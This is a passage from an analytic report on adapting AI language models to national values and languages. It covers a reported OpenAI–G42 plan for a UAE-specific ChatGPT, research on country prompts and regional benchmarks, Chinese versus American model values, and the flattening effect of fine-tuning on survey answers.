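On the day OpenAI published its statement, Semafor reported on a much more political project. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT tuned to the language, political outlook and speech restrictions of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was meant for the country's government. The most contentious claim, from one unnamed person who had worked on the project, is that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI may never have agreed to this.

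Suppose an Emirati official asks for a briefing on foreign criticism of the country's labour laws. The model can adapt its language and tone by writing in formal local Arabic, while still setting out both the criticism and the ministry's reply. Dropping the criticism would change the balance of facts. OpenAI's rule would forbid that omission in the consumer ChatGPT unless the law required it, in which case the user would see a notice. In a version for a government, OpenAI would probably encourage including the criticism but not require it.

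The remaining red lines, against manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, apply to every deployment. An internal tool that drafts speeches in the government's voice does roughly what a press office does, and is unlikely to cross them. The same tool could cross them if the government used it to answer citizens' questions about politics. So the reported aim may well comply with the letter of the rules as long as only officials use the tool. It is harder to reconcile with how OpenAI had presented its relationship with the UAE. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI named the country as the first partner in a programme "rooted in democratic values".

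Albergotti also reports that OpenAI would fine-tune this version, since retraining a whole model would cost too much. Fine-tuning makes the local outlook harder to inspect than prompting does, since Estonia could publish its prompts for parents to read. Nobody can read a political line directly from a model's weights, so outsiders would have to infer it from the answers, and they have little chance to do so when the version is reserved for officials. The ordinary ChatGPT was to remain available in the UAE, with notices where local law restricts an answer.

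It is unclear whether OpenAI finished the special version. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes a series of agreements from November 2026 but doesn't mention that version. Under one, Abu Dhabi is turning regulations into a form AI systems can use to help officials check permits and certificates, starting with food imports. Another is a five-year agreement to work with Inception42, which is part of G42, to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform through government, business and education.

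Inception42 has separately launched Seraj, an Arabic model developed with Microsoft from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The developers trained it further on selected Arabic texts about language, culture, safety and specialist fields, and offer it to governments and companies. They advertise its grasp of dialect and cultural context and do not mention a political line, so it may have no connection with the project Semafor described. In Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says*, Rod Solaimani, OpenAI's policy lead for the region, presents AI sovereignty mainly as processing data inside the country. Local processing matters for privacy and security of supply, but it does not affect the values in the answers.

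### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting is the cheapest way to localise a global model. An instruction such as "Answer as if you are from Jordan" adds a few tokens to each query, requires no training, and carries over to the next model.

An influential 2024 paper by Tao, Viberg, Baker and Kizilcec, *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, tested whether naming a country in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that country's values. It placed the answers of GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which uses survey answers to position countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Without a country in the prompt, the models' answers were, as usual, close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking later versions of GPT to answer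 as an average person from a given country improved the match for 71–81 per cent of countries, but didn't help for the rest.

The models in that test are now old. In July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested four newer ones in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China.

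Each model answered under four conditions. In the first, the researchers only translated the question. In the second, the prompt added that the user was from the country ("I am from Jordan"). The third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer. Wedgwood and colleagues then calculated

gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H),

where B is the model's answer to the plain English question, R its answer under the condition tested, and H the distribution of human answers. The distance d is the normalised Wasserstein distance where the options have an order. Where they have none, it is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. If a model starts 0.34 from the Jordanian answers and ends 0.27 away, its gain is 0.07. A negative gain means that it moved away from them.

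| Model | Translation only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone from… answer?" | Distance left in the last condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.283 |

Translating the questions moved the average answer by between 0.105 and 0.137, but only Gemini's answers ended up closer to those of people who speak the language. A developer therefore can't count on asking a question in Hindi to get answers that reflect Indian values.

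Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country prompts worked about equally well. The forecast prompt removed roughly a fifth of the original distance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, a tenth for Qwen and 6 per cent for Claude. Gemini's figure is less reliable than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the questions under this prompt, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic.

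The distances left in the table are less bad than they look, because they partly reflect disagreement among people, which no prompt of this kind could remove. The 21,008 responses work out to one answer per model, question, country and condition, and a single answer can't match a population as divided as Germans are on caring for parents.

The prompts helped most where a country differs from English-speaking ones in obvious ways. Jordan had the largest forecasting gain for three of the four models. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 in Britain, 0.018 in French-speaking Canada and 0.025 in the United States, and the prompts moved Qwen away from the human answers in all three. The gains varied by subject in a similar way. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science and 0.111 on economic fairness and work, but all the models did poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians would express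 much more trust than they do, and it failed to predict the unusually high trust in the Chinese answers.

This looks like the knowledge of a well-read foreigner, who knows that religion matters more in Jordan than in Britain but has only a vague idea of how Indians regard their courts. Such knowledge can easily turn into stereotype. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which naming a country in the prompt led a model to justify its answers with clichés about that country.

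Three smaller regional models had mostly poor results. Asked to forecast Arabic speakers' answers, GPT-5.4 gained 0.114 and Gemini 0.121, while the Arabic model Jais-2-8B moved 0.022 in the wrong direction. The Hindi model Airavata gained 0.031, about as much as Claude and a third as much as GPT-5.4. YandexGPT-5-Lite gained 0.010 on Russian, against 0.081 for GPT-5.4, but did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when both answered as if they were Russian (0.020 against 0.012). However, the measure starts from each model's own unprompted answer in English, so a regional model that already gave local answers would have little left to gain. The figures are therefore better evidence of how models respond to a country's name than of which model's answers are closest to those of its people.

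For a product that advises users, the second condition may be the most realistic, because a chatbot often knows where someone lives. The gains in that condition were small, and for Qwen slightly negative. GPT-5.4 can evidently predict a country's answers better than it applies that knowledge when a user only mentions the country. Perhaps it shouldn't apply it then, because a woman who writes that she is from Egypt has not asked for the average Egyptian's opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether she should get it. An operator who wants the local view could have the model forecast it first and then use the forecast in its advice, but the study did not test this combination.

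### Who decides which values are admissible

Critics can object that this arrangement gives a foreign company a veto over a country's values. OpenAI writes the rules, interprets them and earns money from the governments that ask for exceptions. It may also have investors close to those governments. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

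OpenAI partly answers this in its account of how it writes the *Model Spec*. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore tries to keep the fixed rules few and make most of the others defaults that developers and users can change. That lets them adapt much of what a country might want to localise, such as teaching methods, forms of address and probably some emphasis on family duty. Regional developers also set limits, as the Swiss did with their charter.

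But the requirement to present facts in a balanced way is also a value. Some governments hold that a ruling family or a religion should not be open to balanced discussion. Under OpenAI's consumer rules, such a government can restrict that discussion only by passing a law, and its citizens will then see the notice. People who believe in open debate will consider this a good outcome, but a company in California still made the choice for the country.

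A government's bargaining power depends largely on its alternatives. Estonia uses Google's models as well as OpenAI's, and Saadjärv told The Innovator that the ministry would negotiate with any European supplier that met its criteria. Both American companies had to agree not to train on student data and to store it in approved data centres. Estonia has no comparable leverage over the *Model Spec*. OpenAI revises it through an internal process that draws on what its staff hear around the world, so a foreign government can give its views but has no vote.

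The objection is also more serious for some governments than others. Estonians can vote out a parliament that sets bad rules for their schools, but they have no such power over OpenAI. An Emirati who wants to read criticism of the monarchy may welcome a limit that the monarchy can't remove. That limit is currently firmest in the consumer version and weakest in versions for schools and ministries, where governments have the most influence over the model. OpenAI could meet much of the objection by making its rules on facts and omissions binding in those versions too.

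## Do home-grown models match the people they are built for?

Supporters of regional models often assume that a model made in a country will suit the people who live there. For the stroke patient's daughter, that could mean that a Korean model correctly states how much care leave her employer must give her, and that its advice weighs her duty to her father roughly as Koreans do. Researchers test local knowledge with exam questions and values with opinion questions, which have no right answers.

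### Exam questions in six languages

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, gave ten models multiple-choice questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Each language had between 100 and 227 questions, from sources such as naturalisation tests and school and civil service exams. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. Some questions cover maths or science and need no local knowledge.

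The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | Country | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperClovaX | South Korea | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 85.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | US | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
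| Typhoon 8B | Thailand | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic-Llama3 8B | Sweden | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

GPT-4o beat HyperClovaX, made by the Korean internet company Naver, by about 16 points in Korean. It beat Typhoon by about 27 points in Thai. Qwen2-72B won in Chinese, but its lead over GPT-4o was less than four points.

All of these models date from 2024, so the scores don't show how well the models a ministry could buy now would do. The models also differ in size. Chae and colleagues group GPT-4o with the models of more than 70 billion parameters, while Typhoon has 8 billion. Much of the 27-point gap may reflect how much more a large model can learn.

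A fairer comparison is between Typhoon and Llama 3 8B, the model its developers started from. Typhoon scored slightly lower in Thai, and Nordic-Llama3, which has the same base, scored one point lower in Norwegian. On this test, the regional training added no measurable local knowledge. In Korean, local training seems to have helped. HyperClovaX beat both Qwen2-72B and the French Mistral-123B by more than 14 points, and Exaone, from the Korean company LG, came first among the small models. Naver and LG trained their models mainly on large collections of Korean text, whereas Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 are adaptations of an American model.

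Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' free-form writing from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each text. The models answered questions about etiquette and continued a passage from a well-known local novel. For fit with Korean norms, GPT-4o led HyperClovaX by 4.8 to 4.3 on the questions, but HyperClovaX led by 4.7 to 4.3 on the stories. Each language had only two or three raters on average, so a half-point difference means little. In Norwegian, Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8 against GPT-4o's 5.0, a gap that is harder to attribute to the choice of raters. Chae and colleagues also found that many home-grown models were easier to prompt into giving harmful answers than the leading global ones.

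### Separating language skill from local knowledge

A model asked about Greek history in Greek may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the history or because its Greek is poor. Translating the question into English removes the language problem but may make the knowledge harder to retrieve, since the model probably learned it from Greek text. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects for roughly 80 models and 13 languages.

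They used two sets of questions, one about local culture and one that needs no local knowledge, and asked both in English and in the local language. They then estimated each model's ability θ from

P(correct) = σ(θ − b),

where b is the difficulty of the question and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Difficulty stays the same when a question is translated, so any change in a model's results between languages shows up as a change in θ. For each model, Zhang and colleagues calculated

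local gap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English)

general gap = θ(non-cultural, local language) − θ(non-cultural, English)

knowledge gap = local gap − general gap.

The general gap measures how much weaker the model is in the local language overall. Subtracting it leaves the advantage the local language gives on cultural questions.

The general gap averaged −0.79, which would lower a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50 per cent in English to 31 per cent in the local language. Yet the knowledge gap was positive in 98 per cent of model-language pairs. Most models recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, but their weaker command of that language often hides this.

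Models from the region had larger gaps in their home language than other models did:

| Models and language | Local gap, home models | Local gap, others | Knowledge gap, home models | Knowledge gap, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Chinese models, Chinese | 1.07 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| 2 UAE models, Arabic | 0.82 | −0.12 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 French models, French | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 2 pan-European models, four languages | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

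In the Chinese and French rows, nearly all of the home advantage in the local gap comes from knowledge rather than better language skill. In the Arabic row, about a third comes from language skill. The European models, which cover many countries at once, have no knowledge advantage.

This is better evidence for local training than the 2024 exam scores, but it doesn't show that home-grown models are more accurate than commercial ones. Each gap is the difference between a single model's scores in the local language and in English. An Arabic model that does poorly in English and moderately in Arabic has a large gap, but it may still answer fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.4. The leading commercial models also answered most cultural questions better in the local language than in English.

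Zhang and colleagues looked separately at five models, each adapted to a single language. All five did better on cultural questions in that language than in English, which general models typically did not. The two Greek models and the Polish one had larger knowledge gaps than general models, while the Persian one and AceGPT-v2, the successor to AceGPT, had slightly smaller gaps. Adaptation apparently improved the models' command of the language without adding much knowledge. Five models is a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues excluded any model that scored 35 per cent or less on any set of questions, which probably removed some of the weakest regional models.

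### The best model in each of 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with over 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. It sorts the questions by how their answers depend on place. Some answers, such as a result in physics, are the same everywhere, while others, such as a speed limit or the daughter's right to care leave, differ between countries. The other two types of question concern a particular place. "Region-anchored" facts, such as major historical events, are well documented in English, while "region-embedded" facts, such as the names of local dishes or folk practices, appear mostly in local sources.

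The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models saw the questions in the original language. Guessing would score 25.

| Model | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 45.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 |

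Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average score, but other models scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in just 8 of those. A government that chose a model from the overall ranking could therefore miss the best one for its language, but the difference in score would rarely be large.

Most of the models in the test are global products, so in the 36 languages where Gemini lost, it may well have lost to GPT-5.5 or Claude rather than to a home-grown model. Apertus did poorly despite its unusually multilingual training text, but an average over 91 languages doesn't show how well it knows Switzerland. The test also required models to reply with a single letter, which penalises those that follow instructions badly.

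INCLUDE-2.0 does point to where a local developer could add something. The four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. Romanou and colleagues also looked for questions that the whole group of models answered no better than chance in both languages. These made up 13.6 per cent of the questions about particular places, and among countries with many questions, the share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. Better language skill won't help there. The models apparently never learned the facts, so somebody has to collect them.

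Language and country are also easy to confuse. Asking in Spanish rather than English helped more than usual with questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than usual with those about Panama and Uruguay. A project like Latam-GPT could get good Spanish results overall even if its model did poorly on questions about a particular member country.

### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

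Research on values has concentrated on whether models from the United States and China differ as their populations do. The results conflict.

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) conclude that models reflect the values of the country they come from. They took 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 to agree or disagree after setting out the arguments on both sides. Each statement had a score from −2 to +2 on one or more of the six scales that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. For example, the American models agreed that "unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree. Negru and colleagues read this as a sign that the Chinese models are more accepting of hierarchy.

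The main comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models answered differently, with the results stretched to a scale from 0 to 100. If the groups had agreed on nine statements out of ten, the comparison would leave out those nine. It can show the direction of a difference, but not its size across all the statements.

Negru and colleagues also give averages over all the relevant statements. The table shows these averages for American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese.

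| Scale, from −2 to +2 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement and success | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

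The averages for the two countries differ by at most 0.23, on a scale four points wide. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 differ from each other by more than the two averages do on all six scales. DeepSeek scores highest of the four models on indulgence and, like the American models, scores low on acceptance of unequal power, although Chinese people score low on indulgence and high on acceptance of unequal power. So the "Chinese" pattern comes largely from Qwen.

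The labels also have weaknesses. The same four models both decided which statements were relevant to each scale and scored them. Four people checked a sample and mostly agreed with the relevance labels, but they came from the United States and Europe, and no Chinese speaker checked the machine translations.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with ten Chinese and ten American models. They used the 36 statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers values such as loyalty, purity and care, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts like divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The models answered each item 20 times, giving only a number. For each questionnaire, the researchers compared the models' average answers with those of individual Chinese and American respondents. They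 first removed any general tendency to give high or low numbers, then calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers are ranked and spaced in the same way and −1 when their patterns are opposite.

Every model was closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to the Chinese was 0.30 lower on average than similarity to the Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference. Prompting in the respondents' language and giving the model their nationality each raised similarity on the survey questions by about 0.04. The moral questionnaire is a less certain guide, because even the average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese.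 Still, this difference in similarity was larger for every model than for that average.

Other survey-based work also finds no home advantage. Czolgowski and Iyasele report this for American, Polish and Chinese models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values in every language tested, although some shifted the other way in Hindi. However, American and Chinese models each showed some bias towards their home culture in a study by Karinshak and colleagues, which Plum, Lutgen and colleagues describe in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025). That study analysed open-ended answers because simple questions might miss such differences.

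### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears if we separate two questions: whether Chinese models are closer to Chinese people than American models are, and whether Chinese models are closer to Chinese people than to Americans. Suppose Americans average 20 and Chinese people 80 on some scale, while an American model scores 25 and a Chinese one 35. The Chinese model is closer to Chinese people than the American model is, which is what Negru and colleagues look for. But it is still much closer to Americans than to Chinese people, which is what Haslett and colleagues measure. The difference of 0.03 that Haslett and colleagues found on the survey questions is a small home effect of this kind.

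The result also depends on which models are tested. With two per country, one unusual model can decide it, and the answers from Qwen and DeepSeek differ enough for that to happen. Another problem is that the question about banning unpaid internships concerns policy, while the one about whether divorce is justifiable is closer to a personal moral judgement. An answer opposing the ban may rest on economic reasons that have little to do with respect for authority.

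A model can also match a population by accident. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models portray all countries in much the same way and place them near the middle of most scales. A model can therefore score well on a country whose people are near the middle, even if it has learned nothing about that country. For this reason, the study also considers how much a model's portrayal of each country differs from its average portrayal of all countries, and this changes which countries and models score well.

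None of the US–China comparisons tests a model adapted specifically for a region. Alibaba and DeepSeek sell worldwide, and Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have had international users in mind. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested regional models against surveys of local values and practices and concluded that even these models lack cultural alignment.

### Answers that change with the format

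All these studies assume that a model has values that a questionnaire can measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute this in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed the format of the questions without changing their meaning, by reversing the order of the options or having the models reply with an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of listing "very important" last for a cultural difference.

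They also tested values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the models rated the versions as recruiters might. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the results strongly on long-term orientation (an effect of 0.770) and indulgence (0.487), but hardly at all on acceptance of unequal power (0.015). A similar difference in instructions may explain some of the dispute over Chinese models, because Negru and colleagues had the models argue both sides first, while Haslett and colleagues accepted only a number.

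In another test, GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in 11 countries. When it had to prefer one country, it produced a ranking, as earlier researchers had found. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, which shows that the ranking had come from the forced choice.

Khan and colleagues also question whether a good match on some values predicts a match on others. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on Hofstede's six scales, then repeated the grouping with fewer scales. With only one or two scales, the new groups matched the original ones only slightly better than chance, in both human and model data. Haslett and colleagues' 19 survey questions are all about what is justifiable, so they are a poor guide to what the same models would advise about caring for a parent.

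Finally, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With automatically optimised prompts that included example answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. On these questions, people from another country were still a better guide to a population than a model imitating it. The scale may explain part of the gap, because a model that must pick one of four options can only give answers spaced a third of the scale apart, whereas national averages can fall anywhere on it and tend to lie close together.

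These results mean that a researcher who asks questions in only one format can't attribute a small difference to the model's values, however often the questions are repeated. This casts doubt on Haslett and colleagues' home effect of 0.03 and on the smallest gains from country prompts that Wedgwood and colleagues report, such as Claude's 0.019. The evidence for a lean towards American answers is stronger, because the lean is ten times as large as the home effect and random variation would not push models from so many companies in the same direction on two questionnaires. A quirk that all the models share could still contribute to it, since Haslett and colleagues used only one wording and one order of options in each language. Khan and colleagues' models also date from 2024, and newer ones may answer more consistently.

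The most informative way to test a regional model is to compare it with its own base model, as was done with Typhoon and its base, Llama. AI Singapore could ask SEA-LION 4.8 and its base, Nemotron, the same questions about family duty in Malay and Thai, with the options in several orders and with and without a request for reasons. If the two models still gave different answers, the regional training would be the likely cause, and a survey of Malaysians or Thais could show whether it had moved the model's answers closer to theirs.

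## What fine-tuning on survey answers changes and what it loses

The most direct way to give a model a population's values is to train it on that population's survey answers. The developer then has to decide what the model should learn when people disagree, and this choice largely determines whether the trained model still reflects minority views. In the German sample, for example, 38 per cent agree that children have a duty to care for their parents and 29 per cent disagree. The developer can train the model to give only the most common answer, "agree". Another option is to make one training example from each respondent, pairing a description of the person with their answer, so that some examples contradict others. The developer can also train the model to reproduce the percentage of respondents who gave each of the five answers.

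### One answer per country

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and assigned each of nine cultures a single answer to each question. It defined cultures by language and averaged the answers of countries that share one, so the "Arabic" answers were the average of Jordan's and Iraq's. The Arabic model learned to answer "strongly agree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women, while the English model learned to answer "disagree".

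Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so GPT-4 reworded each question and swapped in synonyms. A filter then removed versions whose meaning seemed to have changed. With the published settings, this adds about 500 questions. Some bad versions still passed the filter. For example, an item on whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life became one about bringing "vanity to my parents."

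Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on this data cost about $6, and the resulting models scored 8.1 per cent higher than GPT-3.5 on average. But most of the tests measured how well they recognised things like hate speech, abuse and spam, so the gain is only indirect evidence about values.

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built a much larger training set for Sri Lanka from a small survey. They asked 205 people about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They used GPT-5 Mini to find these values in Sri Lankan news reports and turn the reports into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how a value applies. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. Every explanation supports the value, so the training set teaches a value that 51 per cent endorse in the same way as one that 95 per cent endorse. It has no examples of Sri Lankans rejecting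 a value or weighing it against another.

Muthugala and colleagues trained three models on 120,000 of these scenarios and 50,000 general Sinhala instructions, then tested them on 1,000 questions about which of two statements is justifiable. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 61.0 to 86.3 per cent correct. But before training, 18.2 per cent of its answers were not in a valid format. If those counted as errors, about 75 per cent of its valid answers were already correct, and roughly half of the gain came from learning the required format. The same training lowered Aya-Expanse-8B's score from 73.4 to 56.9 per cent. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3 per cent without this training.

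A developer can also put the survey's findings into the prompt. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025) compared this approach with fine-tuning for 18 countries, using the most common answers to 65 survey questions per country. For the prompt, a model turned these answers into written norms, such as that most Americans believe in life after death. The researchers scored how close each model came to the most common answers on the remaining questions, with 100 as a perfect match.

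| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Survey answers in the prompt | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |
| Written norms in the prompt | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 61.87 | 64.91 | 65.99 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 62.48 | 61.28 | 66.20 |

On the largest model, the norms added 2.69 points and plain fine-tuning added 0.44. Fine-tuning on reasoning that drew on the norms added up to 1.35. On the smallest model, fine-tuning worked better than the norms, perhaps because that model was worse at writing and applying them. All the gains are small, and 65 questions per country is very little training data.

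Wang and colleagues also tried deriving the norms from all the answers to a question, ranked by popularity. This added only 0.39 points on the largest model. They suspect that the extra information acted as noise. It could hardly have helped in this test, because the correct answer was always the most common one, which minority answers can't help a model predict.

### Six models lose their differences

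Training on individual answers at least keeps the disagreement in the data. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tried this with six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used answers to 31 World Values Survey questions from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. Each example described the respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. With three wordings of each question, this came to 24,324 examples from only 280 people. The models then answered the same questions in the role of 80 other respondents per country.

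The researchers measured how similar two answers a and b are on an ordered scale with n options by

S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1).

For options without an order, S is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. *Alignment* is the average similarity between a model's answer and the answer of the person it imitates. *Diversity* is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for two people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

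Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it greatly reduced diversity.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used per question before | Options used per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
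| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | | 3.61 | |

After training, Gemma gave practically one answer to each question, whether it was imitating a Nigerian or a New Zealander. When the researchers left Americans and Australians out of the training data, the diversity of its answers fell to 0.5.

The human figure of 37.9 is hard to match because it includes disagreement between individuals as well as between countries. A model given only someone's age, sex, class and country can't predict most of the disagreement between individuals. But the models were closer to the human figure before training than after it.

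Zhang and colleagues also looked at the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst. Qwen 2.5's alignment with them fell from 51.5 to 37.6, but three of the six models improved on this group, so the pattern was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data was the only condition in which all six models got worse.

### Why a flattened model can score well

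Suppose 60 per cent of people answer yes to a question and 40 per cent answer no. A model that always answers yes matches a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time. A model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time does so only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second model reproduces the population's split exactly but gets the lower score.

Similarity scores that give credit for near misses have the same problem. The table compares three ways of answering the question about caring for parents, using the German percentages.

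| How the model answers | Exact matches, % | Average similarity, % |
|---|---|---|
| Always "agree" | 37.6 | 73.2 |
| Always "neither" | 15.2 | 74.1 |
| In the same proportions as Germans | 26.4 | 67.5 |

A model that always answers "neither" gets the best score, although only 15 per cent of Germans give that answer. "Neither" is the median answer, and on an ordered scale no other fixed answer has a smaller average distance from everyone's. The Wasserstein distance avoids this flaw because it would be zero only for a model that gives each answer as often as Germans do.

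The alignment score in *Aligned but Flattened* therefore rewards flattening on many questions, so a rise of a few points doesn't show that a model has learned anything about 14 cultures. But the score can't fully explain the flattening. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents said "somewhat", yet nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a cautious middle position close to most human answers. "Somewhat" would have scored better, because an option that more than half of people choose is always the median.

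Across all the questions, only 46 to 58 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers matched the most common human answer. The models mostly gave the same answer each time to a given question, but it was often not the one people chose most.

### Decoding, data or training

The models also did not train on the alignment score. In the usual form of fine-tuning, the loss for each example is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the respondent's answer. If 60 per cent say yes and q is now the model's probability of yes, the average loss is

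−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

Suppose 60% of respondents choose the first of two survey answers, and a model gives that answer probability q. The model's average log loss on individual responses is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at q = 0.99. With enough varied examples, training on individual answers should therefore teach a model the real split.

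The model's answers can still vary too little because of decoding, the way it chooses an answer from these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option in proportion to its probability, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues used 0, so a model that had learned the 60/40 split perfectly would say yes every time. Their results can't show whether the fine-tuned models had lost the minority answer or still gave it a probability of 40 per cent. Reading the probabilities directly would show which was the case.

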